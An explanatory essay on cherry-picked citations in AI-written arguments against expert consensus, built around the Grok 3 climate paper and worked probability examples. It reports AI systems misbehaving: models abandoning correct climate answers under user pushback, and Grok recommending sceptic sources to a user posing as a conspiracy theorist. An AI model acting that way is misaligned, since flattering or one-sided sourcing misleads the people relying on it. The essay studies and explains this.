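# Selective citation and omitted counterevidence in AI arguments against expert consensus

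## What is selective citation, and what does an AI's case against consensus look like?

Selective citation, or cherry-picking, means citing sources because they favour a conclusion while leaving out comparable sources that do not. This is accepted in court, where the opposing lawyer can present what was left out. In science it misleads readers, even when every source is real and correctly described, because they tend to take the evidence in front of them as a fair sample of all the evidence. People did this long before AI systems began writing long arguments with references, some of them against conclusions that nearly all experts accept.

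### The Grok 3 paper

In March 2025 a small journal, *Science of Climate Change*, published an article whose lead author was Grok 3 beta, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* argued that human emissions of carbon dioxide are not the cause of global warming. It disputed the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The human authors were Jonathan Cohler, who gave his own firm as his affiliation; David Legates, a retired University of Delaware professor; the astrophysicist Willie Soon; and Franklin Soon of Marblehead High School in Massachusetts.

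The argument runs roughly as follows. Humans emit about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, around 4% of the 230 billion that move through the atmosphere, and a molecule of carbon dioxide stays there for only about four years, so human emissions cannot accumulate. Temperature changes 6 to 12 months before carbon dioxide does, which suggests that warming causes carbon dioxide to rise. Climate models match the monthly satellite record poorly, with an R² (the share of the variation a model accounts for) between 0.05 and 0.3. Researchers have published 27 reconstructions of the Sun's past output, and the IPCC relies on one that varies very little. With a more variable reconstruction, and without the official corrections to thermometer records, the Sun could explain 50 to 100% of the warming, according to the paper.

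The paper cites 47 references. Ten of them have Willie Soon, Legates or Hermann Harde, the physicist who edits the journal, among their authors. Five appeared in the journal itself. According to Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?*, a fact-check of the paper, the journal's stated aim is to publish work that contradicts the IPCC's "often very unilateral climate hypotheses". A journal with that aim selects for disagreement with the IPCC before any author chooses what to cite from it.

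In the note on who contributed what, the human authors explain how some of the references were added. The group, which included Soon, reports that it spotted "critical oversights", such as missing papers by Harde and Soon, and that Grok revised its assessment after seeing them. They describe the result as Grok's "true belief".

Promoters of the paper left that part out. The newsletter writer Blackmon called it a "sterile analysis by AI tech" and stressed that no government or billionaire's foundation had paid for its conclusions. Robert Malone, known for contrarian claims about Covid-19, announced that the climate scam was over, in a blog post that drew more than a million views. An AI author is appealing because it has no career or grant to protect, but Grok's co-authors influenced what it read, which could bias its conclusions even if it began neutral.

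In *Experts warn ‘AI-written’ paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, a fact-check for the news agency AFP, Jacob collected objections from researchers that vary a good deal in strength. Mark Neff, a professor of environmental sciences, said that language models cannot reason and only predict words. That claim was doubtful in 2025 and is more doubtful now. In any case, an argument is not false because a language model wrote it. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, said the AI was used to make an old argument look new, which may well be true but does not refute the argument.

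Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, said the solar study that Grok relied on depends on a single outlier among the reconstructions, one that later investigators found to be "completely made up". If he is right, the solar part of the case has very little support. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who tracks scientific malpractice, noticed that the authors listed their datasets but none of their prompts, the instructions they typed to the model. Without the prompts, nobody can tell how the model selected its sources or how far people selected them for it. Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher at the University of Maryland, added that anyone can claim an AI wrote something and that it is therefore unbiased.

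Grok's official account on X disowned the paper and accused it of "data cherry-picking". The accusation should count for almost nothing, because a chatbot's verdict on a paper can depend heavily on who asks and how.

The authors responded in a press release that they say they drafted with Grok 3 beta. The group Camp Constitution reproduces it in *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*. They said that AFP had quoted an outdated version of Grok, that the paper had no outside funding, and that Soon's employer, not Soon, had handled the oil-industry money his critics bring up. They refused to release their prompts, arguing that nobody asks human scientists to reveal their thought processes. They also pointed to their 47 sources, "many IPCC-aligned".

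That last claim is true, but it is a weak answer to the charge of one-sidedness. Fifteen of the 47 references first appear in a digression on future emissions scenarios, which have no bearing on whether carbon dioxide causes warming. Others, such as papers by Schmidt and by Michael Mann, appear at the start as the view to be refuted. A reference list can be full of mainstream work while the passages that make the argument rely on a handful of like-minded authors.

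The group returned in 2026 with a paper on ocean heat. According to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *A Clarinetist, a High School Student, and Some Climate Deniers*, the group credited Grok, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT with help that included research, literature synthesis and "independent 'peer review'". They wanted to list the models as authors, but many journals forbid it. They claimed that the roughly 4,000 Argo floats, robots that measure the ocean, are too few to show that it is warming. Henri Drake, an earth scientist at the University of California, Irvine, replied that this is backwards, because the designers chose the number of floats to measure warming to the precision they wanted. The *Bulletin* also found that Cohler's affiliation with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had been as a clarinet teacher. That is fair to report about a "leading scientist", but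 it has no bearing on the statistics. The use of four models matters more, because their agreement is weak evidence if the same people chose what all four saw.

### Four faults of a cited argument

Critics of AI-written arguments often treat four complaints as one, though each needs a different remedy. A cited source may not exist, may not contain what the writer attributes to it, or may be accurately described but bad work. Or the sources may be real, decent and fairly described, but the writer may have picked them from one side.

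In the Grok paper, the human authors admit that Grok was so unreliable with references that they had to make "extensive revisions". Some errors remain. In the conclusion, the reference number for a study by Harde points to a 1996 article on air trapped in Antarctic ice. This does little harm, since the right study is elsewhere in the list. More strangely, the paper supports its statement that leading climate models share half their code by citing a 2005 correction to an article about soot, and nothing in the correction's title suggests that it deals with shared code.

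Anyone can find such things with a citation check, which means opening each cited source to confirm that it exists and says what the argument claims. This catches invented and misdescribed sources, and can catch some poor ones. For example, the Grok paper's references include a report from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and a lecture on YouTube. But someone checking the references could read all of Soon's solar study and not learn what Schmidt knows about the record it relies on.

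Another climate document, a US Energy Department report, shows both poor sourcing and omission. In its fact-check of the report, the news site Carbon Brief quotes an expert who objected to the report's figures on how carbon dioxide helps plants grow. The expert said the figures came mainly from a disreputable website, included many studies of potted plants in greenhouses, and were more than double those in the best literature. A reader could discover these problems by looking up the figures. The expert also complained that the report never weighed the gains against the losses from a changing climate. Checking citations would not reveal that omission, because the report has no citation on those losses to check.

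### What a one-sided choice leaves out

Calling a writer's citations one-sided means comparing them with the candidate pool, which is the full set of relevant studies or documents the writer could have cited. The pool usually includes some counterevidence, meaning evidence that would lower a reasonable reader's confidence in the conclusion. A source that contradicts the conclusion without giving a reason to doubt it, as an angry blog post might, is not counterevidence.

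Cook (2020), a researcher on climate misinformation, points to two examples of relevant counterevidence. Abraham et al. (2014) summarised how other scientists had refuted contrarian papers, and Benestad et al. (2016) tried to replicate such papers and found flaws, including inappropriate statistics. Neither is among the 47 references. Both are older than most of the papers Grok relied on, so they cannot have refuted those papers. But a writer testing a contrarian literature, rather than presenting it, would want to know that others had checked its earlier results and found them faulty.

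No writer can cite everything, and leaving a study out is often just good editing. The exception is a systematic review, which tries to find and appraise all the studies on a question by a stated, repeatable method. In the dispute over prompts, the Grok authors are partly right, because an ordinary scientific paper does not come with a record of every search behind it. But they said they were synthesising recent literature, not reporting one new measurement, and they concluded from that literature that a whole field is wrong. Readers need to know how they chose the literature to judge that conclusion.

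"Consensus" means the conclusion that most qualified experts on a question accept at a given time. Cook cites studies that measured it by what scientists think and by what published papers conclude, and on climate the two measures agree. Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?*, another fact-check, quotes the IPCC's statement that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming". A consensus is strong evidence, usually much stronger than one paper, but experts can be wrong, and their own selective citation can lead them into error. A dissenting case is an argument, with cited evidence, that a consensus is wrong. The term covers both good and bad arguments.

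Flack, Cook and colleagues (2026) distinguish cherry-picking from "slothful induction" in *Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change*. Cherry-picking emphasizes the evidence shown, as when a writer describes one growing glacier and ignores the many that are shrinking. Slothful induction means reaching a conclusion while ignoring relevant evidence, and it emphasizes a supposed absence of evidence, as in "there's no evidence for climate change". The Grok paper seems to do both. If Schmidt's account is correct, the choice of solar record is cherry-picking. The abstract's claim that human-caused warming "lacks empirical substantiation" is much closer to slothful induction.

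*Missci* (2024), a dataset of fallacies in misrepresented science, merges cherry-picking and claims that no evidence exists into a single "fallacy of exclusion". That seems sensible for labeling bad arguments, but the distinction is useful for checking them. A reader who suspects cherry-picking needs to find out whether the cited study is typical of its kind, while a claim that no evidence exists requires a search, and a single good study can refute it.

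The 4% argument fits neither. Flack and colleagues use a near-identical claim as their example of oversimplification, because it leaves out part of a scientific model rather than part of the evidence. Human emissions are small beside natural ones, but nature also absorbs roughly as much carbon as it emits, so the comparison should be with nature's net contribution. In the Grok paper's own figures, the oceans take up about 5 billion tonnes a year and the land about 3, while humans emit 10. By those figures, nature removes more carbon than it adds, so the yearly rise has to come from people.

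Flack and colleagues found fallacies in all 46 of the contrarian claims they analyzed, most often slothful induction and cherry-picking. This doesn't show that dissent is always fallacious. They drew their examples from 20 conservative think tanks and blogs, and replaced any that made only a probabilistic argument. They then added whatever hidden premise each remaining argument needed to be logically valid. For example, "Some glaciers are growing, so glaciers are fine" is valid only with the absurd premise that if glaciers are growing anywhere, they are fine everywhere. The method is good at showing how a sweeping claim goes wrong, but it was not designed to judge a careful dissenter who claims only that the odds have shifted.

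### Why AI makes the problem sharper

Most chatbots do not argue against expert consensus unless prompted. The climate scientist Hausfather (2025) argues in *Consensus machines* that language models tend towards mainstream answers because their training makes common and consistent answers the most likely, and that users have to push to get anything else on climate. Some dissenters accept much of this description but see it as a weakness. *AI models and their "knowledge" of climate change* (2026), an essay on the climatologist Judith Curry's website, argues that a model repeats the consensus because its training text is full of it, not because it has investigated anything. This is a reasonable warning, since a model's agreement alone adds little to what the experts have already said.

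The same goes for a model's disagreement, and models are easy to push. UN News' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes a test by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed correct climate answers from 15 models. Every model gave way, and about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. Even the best models were right only 71 to 77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. These results make the Grok paper's account of a model revising its assessment in dialogue hard to interpret, because the same paper could result whether the model had met better evidence or yielded to its user.

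An AI can change which sources it recommends to suit a user who hasn't argued for anything. The AI Incident Database records a test in which researchers asked Grok whom to trust on climate. It named climate scientists and journalists when they posed as a conventional user, but when they posed as a conspiracy theorist it offered "climate truth-tellers", chosen partly by how often sceptics were sharing them. The people on the second list and their writings are real, so the two answers differed only in whom Grok selected.

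A deep research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads sources over many steps and writes a cited report. It can get through more papers in an afternoon than most readers will in a year. This is one reason to take a dissenting case from an AI seriously, since it may have found something the experts missed. But it also means the reader has no independent sense of which papers the AI could have cited. A specialist reading a colleague's paper notices when a well-known study is missing. To notice such a gap in the Grok paper, a lay reader would need to know the literature on carbon isotopes, solar physics, satellite temperatures and weather-station records, and few specialists know all four.

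Answering such a case takes more work than producing it. Drake, speaking to the *Bulletin* about the ocean paper, cited the rule of thumb that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. Kevin Trenberth, who contributed to three IPCC assessments, called the same paper "absolute nonsense" and said he did not want to waste his time on it. His reluctance is understandable, but his reply doesn't tell readers what the paper left out.

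## Why can checking every citation not reveal cherry-picking?

If all 47 references in the Grok paper existed and the paper described them accurately, a reader could check every one carefully and still not know whether the authors had picked them from one side, because the references don't contain that information.

### Two pools, one result

A citation check compares a report only with the sources it cites. The reader would get the same result whether most of the other studies the report could have cited agreed with those sources or disagreed with them, so the check can't show which is the case.

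Reading only the cited sources cannot reveal cherry-picking, whether the checker is a specialist or a program that reads each one in full. Following a cited study's own references is often a good way to do better, but that is already a search of the wider literature. The search is also limited, because the references include only earlier work that the study's authors chose to cite.

A reader can check the claim "this study found harm" by opening that study, while checking "no comparable study found otherwise" requires looking at every comparable study. Arguments against a consensus seldom make the second claim outright, but many depend on something close to it, since six studies that found harm are weak evidence of harm if fifty others looked and found none.

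A single omitted paper is usually not enough to show that an argument is cherry-picked. Real effects do not show up in every study, and even a fair summary of a true claim will leave out some contrary results. To judge whether the citations are selective, a reader has to count the studies that point each way and compare the totals.

### Six studies out of sixty

Suppose sixty independent studies have tested whether a substance is harmful. If it is safe, each study has a 10% chance of reporting harm, through bad luck or bad methods. If it is harmful, the chance is 60%. Experts think the substance is safe, and a reader who respects them starts with a 1% belief that it is harmful. A user then asks an AI for six studies showing harm, and it cites six that all pass a citation check.

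The weight of this evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the substance is harmful than if it is safe. For one study that reports harm, the ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.1, or 6. If the six studies were random draws from the sixty, the reader could multiply their ratios to get 6⁶ = 46,656. The odds of harm would then rise from 1:99 to about 471:1, which raises the reader's probability of harm from 1% to about 99.8%.

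But the AI was looking for studies that report harm, and it could pick any six of the sixty. It would have succeeded whenever at least six such studies existed, so the reader has learned only that there are at least six. If the substance is safe, about six of the sixty should report harm anyway, and the probability of at least six is about 0.56. If it is harmful, about 36 should, and at least six is nearly certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.8, so the reader's belief in harm should rise from 1% to just under 2%.

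Even if the substance is safe, the AI has a better than even chance of finding six real studies to cite against it. A reader who assumed those studies were picked at random would then be 99.8% sure the substance is harmful.

If the reader instead learned that exactly six of the sixty studies report harm, the evidence would favour safety by more than 200 trillion to one. Each of the 54 studies that found no harm has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.9, or about 0.44, and together they far outweigh the factor of 46,656 from the six that did. Real studies share methods and mistakes, so the exact figure isn't reliable, but the full set of studies would still clearly favour safety.

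The size of the pool of studies matters as much as the choice of studies from it. The table shows how much evidence six chosen studies provide when the AI could pick them from pools of different sizes, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Studies in the pool | Chance of at least six reporting harm if safe | Same chance if harmful | Likelihood ratio | Belief in harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
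| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.047 | 46,656 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.998 | 89 | 47% |
| 60 | 0.56 | nearly 1 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 200 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 1.0 | 1.0% |

A reference list with six entries looks the same in all four rows.

Trusting the AI helps the reader surprisingly little. A reader who is 90% sure that the AI drew its six studies at random from the sixty, and allows a 10% chance that it cherry-picked them, should end up only 2.5% confident that the substance is harmful. A reader who is 99% sure should reach about 9%, and one who is 99.9% sure should reach only about 46%. These figures are low because, even if the substance is harmful, six randomly drawn studies would all report harm only about 5% of the time, so a unanimous list is itself a reason to suspect cherry-picking.

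Evidence chosen to support one side can still be informative. If the user had asked for eighteen studies reporting harm and the AI had found them, a reader who knew that the pool held about sixty studies should raise their belief in harm to about 99.9%, since a safe substance would very rarely produce that many. The AI's stopping at six tells the reader nothing, because the user set that number. It would have told the reader more if the AI had been free to cite others.

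### The requirement of total evidence

In a 1950 book on probability, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard rule against reasoning from only part of what one knows. Under his "requirement of total evidence", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains it, a scientist should base degrees of belief on all the relevant evidence available at the time. The encyclopedia's *Evidence* (2006) distinguishes two ways in which further evidence can defeat a belief. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. The 54 omitted studies would rebut the claim of harm. Learning that the AI picked its six studies undercuts the claim, even if the reader never finds out what the others reported.

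The requirement to use all the available evidence took some work to justify, though it sounds obvious. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer considered a bet on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor can work out the probability that Eclipse wins given only that the champion jockey will ride him, or given that and everything else the bettor knows. Ayer asked why the probability based on more evidence should be the better guide, since each is correct relative to its own evidence.

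In 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that running a free experiment before choosing among several actions never lowers the value a person can expect. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out his short proof in full. Each action has a value under each outcome of the experiment, weighted by the probability of that outcome. Without the experiment, the person must choose one action for all outcomes, so the best they can expect is the largest total of these weighted values that any single action gives. With the experiment, they can choose the best action for each outcome, so they can expect the sum of the best weighted values. That sum can't be smaller, because they can still choose the same action every time. Torsell also shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had already proved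 a similar result in a note he never published.

Good's proof needs two conditions that the reader of an AI's report may not meet. Getting the evidence has to take almost no time or effort, but reading sixty studies takes a lot of both, which is often why people ask an AI. The person also has to know what experiment they are running, because the proof assumes they revise their beliefs using the right probabilities for each outcome. A reader who mistakes six picked studies for six random ones is using the wrong probabilities, so the proof doesn't apply to them, and they may well make a worse decision after reading the report than they would have before.

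Some philosophers object to the requirement of total evidence. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, argued that people estimate probabilities all the time without listing their evidence, and often could not list it if they tried. For example, nobody could write down everything they know that bears on how long a friend will live. This is a fair complaint about a rule that asks for a complete list, but it matters less here because the reader in the example needs only a count of the results or some knowledge of how the AI chose which ones to cite.

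### Conditioning on how the evidence was chosen

Knowing how a piece of evidence came to light can matter as much as knowing what it is. The Monty Hall puzzle is the best-known case. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers a switch to door 3. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on arguments that show only one side, points out that the right answer depends on the host's rule:

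- If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, door 3 is the better bet, with a two-thirds chance of hiding the money.
- If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally good.
- If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching is certain to lose.

The contestant sees exactly the same thing in all three cases.

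In *Updating Probabilities* (2014), Grünwald and Joseph Halpern describe the mistake as using too small a space of possibilities. The puzzle's "naive space" has three possibilities, one for each place the money could be. The "sophisticated space" also includes the host's protocol, meaning what he would have done in each case. Ordinary conditional probability gives the right answer in the sophisticated space. Grünwald credits the point partly to a 1985 paper by the statistician Glenn Shafer. In an editorial on Shafer's work, Aldrich, Dawid and colleagues (2022) go further, saying he showed that conditional probabilities have no clear meaning without a well-defined protocol for learning new information.

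How six studies were chosen affects what they reveal about the pool they came from. Suppose 36 of the sixty studies report harm in one pool, and only six do in another. If a reader picks six studies without regard to their results, all six are 1,947,792 times more likely to report harm in the first pool, because 36 studies contain that many different sets of six. But if an AI picks its six at random from only the studies that report harm, it has 1,947,792 possible sets in the first pool and one in the second, so it is 1,947,792 times less likely to pick any particular set in the first. The two factors cancel exactly, so the AI's list gives the reader no reason to favour either pool.

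Under a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random", a reader can safely ignore how the information was selected. Roughly, the chance of being told something has to be the same in every situation in which it is true. A random draw of studies meets this condition, but a search for support does not, because an AI looking for six studies that show harm is far more likely to cite a given one when there are few others like it.

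Yudkowsky gives a simpler case with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. Yudkowsky says that the probability of a heads-biased coin could then be almost anything. Simple arithmetic confirms this, because the same true report supports different conclusions depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing the results, the report favours a heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the evidence favours a tails-biased coin by 16 to 1. If the speaker always names three heads when there are at least three, the report gives almost no information, favouring a heads-biased coin by about 1.4 to 1.

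In practice, it is hard to find out which protocol a speaker followed. Grünwald notes that it is often unclear what else a speaker could have said, and that people may realize only afterwards that they need to ask. The Grok authors' unpublished prompts matter because prompts such as "find the best evidence on both sides" and "find papers that support us" could produce the same reference list, but the list should persuade a reader much more if it came from the first prompt.

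Yudkowsky warns against using this lesson to dismiss any unwelcome evidence on the grounds that someone must have filtered it. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Filtered Evidence* likewise says that such evidence can be highly misleading and still useful. In the sixty-study example, the six picked studies should raise belief slightly. Ignoring them would be a mistake, though a much smaller one than being 99.8% sure.

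### Dissent that needs no survey of the literature

Some arguments do not depend on the evidence they leave out. Suppes complained that deductive logic has nothing like a requirement of total evidence. It doesn't need one, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. An AI that proves a theorem can leave out every paper by mathematicians who doubted it without weakening the proof.

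A demonstrated counterexample is similar. When experts believe that no practical attack on a system exists, they are the ones making a claim about every possible attack, so the dissenter needs to show only one that is practical.

This happened in July 2026 to HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let people check that a message comes from whoever claims to have sent it. In May, the US standards agency NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) that HAWK had reached the next stage after 18 months of evaluation. Experts had real but qualified confidence in it. A participant in the pqc-forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted NIST's remark that HAWK relied on "relatively novel security assumptions". NIST's report also said that known techniques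 against the underlying problem "currently appear inapplicable" to the number fields HAWK uses.

A secret key in HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, is roughly a hidden rearrangement of a regular grid of points in very many dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that anyone who found a certain extra symmetry of this grid could recover the key by solving a problem about half the size, but they did not have such a symmetry for HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found one after reviewing the literature and running many computations. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

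Others could check the attack on HAWK by running it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the released program takes a public key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, and recovers a working secret key in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. It then signs a message, and HAWK's reference software accepts the signature. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that one can just send over the code and let anyone try it. The signature would be valid whatever the paper's reference list left out. HAWK's designers, who had seen the work since June, confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after publication. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page now lists it as withdrawn.

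The exemption covers only what someone has demonstrated or proved. The program attacks only HAWK-256. For the sizes meant for real use, Straznickas and Weis rely on a proof and an estimate of the computation needed, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. They estimate that breaking HAWK-512 would take at most 2¹⁰⁸ basic operations, down from 2¹⁵⁰ but still far more than anyone can perform. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK can still be used securely but would then be too inefficient to compete. An account that left this out could mislead people about how badly the attack had damaged HAWK, even though the demonstration was sound. Someone who wanted to conclude that this whole branch of cryptography is unsafe would need to survey it.

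Anthropic published a second result on the same day, and the pool matters more there. The model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, making it 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. That comparison covers every earlier attack, so omitting a better one would make it wrong. Nobody can run the full attack either. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in it, and Cryptography Engineering questions how real the speedup is.

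Computer-checked proofs avoid much of this trouble, but someone still has to make sure the computer checked the right statement. Cryptography Engineering notes that proofs in Lean, a language that lets a machine verify each step, are very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated. An AI could therefore prove something true but irrelevant. Reading the statement carefully guards against this, though it may take an expert. Again, a survey of the literature would not help.

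A third case is a demonstrated error in the study on which a consensus rests. If a dissenter shows that the study added up a column wrongly or counted the same patients twice, that remains an error whatever other papers find. Gavin Schmidt's objection to the solar record in the Grok paper is of this kind, though he was defending the consensus. Whether such an error overturns the consensus depends on what other evidence supports it. A dissenter who refutes one of twenty independent studies and calls the matter settled is again selecting evidence, because the other nineteen are left out.

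Checking every citation also can't reveal cherry-picking in an argument that only looks like a proof. A writer can arrange cited findings as numbered premises and deduce that a whole field is wrong. The deduction may be valid, but each premise is an empirical claim that counterevidence could undermine. Suppes proved that small doubts about the premises can add up. If each of ten premises has a probability of at least 95%, logic guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 50%.

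### Would an expert notice the gaps?

One could object that a specialist should do the checking instead of a layperson, because a specialist would notice that important studies were missing from the reference list. This is often true, and it takes less knowledge than one might think. Suppose an expert has read ten of the sixty studies, more or less by chance, and remembers that one reported harm and nine did not. Those ten alone favour safety by about 246 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than six picked studies can provide for harm.

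But the expert spots cherry-picking by drawing on outside knowledge of the pool of evidence, which checking the report's citations does not provide. Yudkowsky makes a similar exception for people who know a dispute well. They already know the best arguments for their own side, so even when the other side leaves those arguments out, they can take its facts more or less at face value.

HAWK shows how well this can work. The people who could judge the attack were easy to reach, and Pulles, who had helped prove the result it built on, was also on HAWK's design team. Van Gent said afterwards that only one modest step had been missing. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later that week. Few disputed questions have such a small, well-informed group of experts who are so willing to give up their own design when someone breaks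 it.

Expert checking fails when the expert's own knowledge comes from a selected sample. The ten studies above are strong evidence only because the expert came across them by chance. If researchers in the field mostly publish, teach and cite studies that found no harm, the studies the expert remembers are also a selected sample, and the expert may not notice what a one-sided case for the same view leaves out. This matters most when an AI's case against the consensus is accurate, because it might then look badly sourced to the people best placed to judge it.

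Expert review can also fail because experts notice when a landmark study is missing, but in the sixty-study example the 54 omitted studies may all be minor papers that few people have read. Omissions are even harder to notice when an argument spans several fields, as the Grok paper does. An expert may also never check the argument. Anthropic says its researchers spent most of their time in recent months checking the model's results rather than producing them, and it expects academic cryptography as a whole to face the same difficulty. Most fields have no program that can determine in four hours who is right.

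When an expert says that an AI left out important work, a lay reader cannot check that claim any more easily than the AI's case, because it is about the whole pool of studies. If the expert then lists six studies that found no harm, the reader has two hand-picked lists. To convince that reader, the expert would do better to report the results of every study on last year's course reading list, including any that weaken the expert's case, because nobody chose that list to answer the AI.

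## What can a reader infer when the arguer chooses the evidence?

Most readers have to judge from whatever evidence the arguer chose to show them. Economists have studied that position since around 1980 in disclosure games, where a receiver has to judge something from the evidence a sender chooses to show. The sender can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A reader who has checked every citation in an AI's report is in much the same position as the receiver. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, describes a sender who can prove each result it discloses but cannot prove that it has disclosed everything.

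### How silence can give everything away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that such a sender may reveal all it knows. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, based a simple game on this argument. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more when the guess is accurate, and the sender earns more when it is high.

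Suppose receivers at first treat silence as meaningless and guess 3, the average. Senders who hold a 4 or a 5 do better by reporting it, so the silent ones hold 1, 2 or 3. Receivers who realize this lower their guess to 2, so senders with a 3 now do better by reporting it. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so senders with a 2 report as well. Only senders with a 1 have no reason to report, so silence means 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

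Suppose an AI has the results of sixty studies of a substance and argues that the substance is harmful. A reader could count every study the AI left out as a finding of no harm. The AI would then lose by omitting a study that found harm and gain nothing by omitting one that didn't, so the reader would not need to trust it. But the reader has to know that the AI has sixty results, because otherwise they can't count how many are missing.

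### When the sender may have nothing more to show

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops if the sender might have no evidence. Suppose that half of all senders in the number game never receive a number, and that they cannot prove it. The numbers they would have received average 3. Senders with 3 or more still report, but those with 1 or 2 stay silent, because the reader cannot tell them apart from senders without a number. The reader's best guess after silence is then about 2.6.

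Hyun Song Shin extended this to senders who hold an unknown amount of good and bad news. These senders disclose the good news and dispose of the bad, as Gao summarises it in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022). The receiver sees only the good news and has to guess how much bad news there was.

This is close to the situation of someone reading an AI's case against a consensus. The sixty-study example can be reused here, with the same chances that a study reports harm (60% if the substance is harmful, 10% if it is safe) and the same 1% starting belief. This time the AI shows every study that reports harm, instead of stopping at a number the user set, and there are six. The reader doesn't know how many studies exist and thinks six and sixty equally likely.

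If six studies exist, all of them reported harm. The chance of that is 0.6⁶, or about 0.047, if the substance is harmful and 0.1⁶, or one in a million, if it is safe. If sixty exist, exactly six reported harm and 54 did not, and those six could be any of 50,063,860 possible sets. For a safe substance the chance is 50,063,860 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁵⁴, or about 0.169. For a harmful one it is 50,063,860 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵⁴, which is less than one in a quadrillion. The reader weights the two pool sizes equally.

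| | Chance if six studies exist | Chance if sixty exist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance is harmful | 0.047 | practically 0 | 0.023 |
| Substance is safe | 0.000001 | 0.169 | 0.085 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.023 divided by 0.085, or about 0.28, so the reader's belief in harm should fall from 1% to about 0.3%. The reader should be slightly less worried after seeing six real, correctly described studies that all report harm. Sixty studies of a safe substance would produce about six false alarms, and that explains the list better than anything else does.

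The result depends heavily on what the reader believes about the pool. The six studies count in favour of harm only if the reader is more than about 78% sure that no others exist. A reader who is 99% sure should raise their belief in harm to about 22%.

The inference also depends on whether the AI listed every study that found harm or stopped early. Eighteen such studies from a pool of sixty, supplied at a user's request, were strong evidence of harm. But if the AI lists every study in that pool that found harm, and there are only eighteen, the same list favours safety by about 6 to 1, because a harmful substance should have produced about 36.

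### Why one reader should be more sceptical than another

A reader who expects the sender to hold more evidence should be less persuaded by whatever the sender shows. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves a general version of this. Because evidence comes in many kinds, such as witness statements and DNA tests, "more evidence" needs a definition. Rappoport's compares pairs of senders in which one has more evidence and could pass for the other by withholding some of it. One reader expects more evidence than another if, for every such pair, the first reader thinks the sender with more evidence is relatively more likely than the second reader does.

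Under that definition, the receiver who expects more evidence responds less favourably to every sender, whatever the receiver's preferences. Conversely, if two receivers consider the same set of senders possible and one responds less favourably to every sender under all preferences, that one must expect more evidence in this sense. Rappoport assumes that the players settle on the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its own.

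In the number game, if 90% of senders received a number instead of 50%, the best guess after silence would drop from about 2.6 to 1.7. Rappoport cites a similar pattern among jurors. Those who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence, presumably because they expect the prosecution to have more evidence.

For the same reason, a reader should be less persuaded by six studies from a deep research agent that can go through a thousand papers than by the same six from someone who had read only ten. The theorem also supports the intuition that senders do better when the receiver thinks they are probably honest. "Honest" here means showing all the evidence, so a record of accurate quotation does not establish that a sender is honest.

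### When chosen evidence is better than random evidence

Results picked to impress are often at least as useful to a reader as a random sample of the same size, if the reader knows how the arguer picked them. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random sample with one made up of the highest results from a larger pool.

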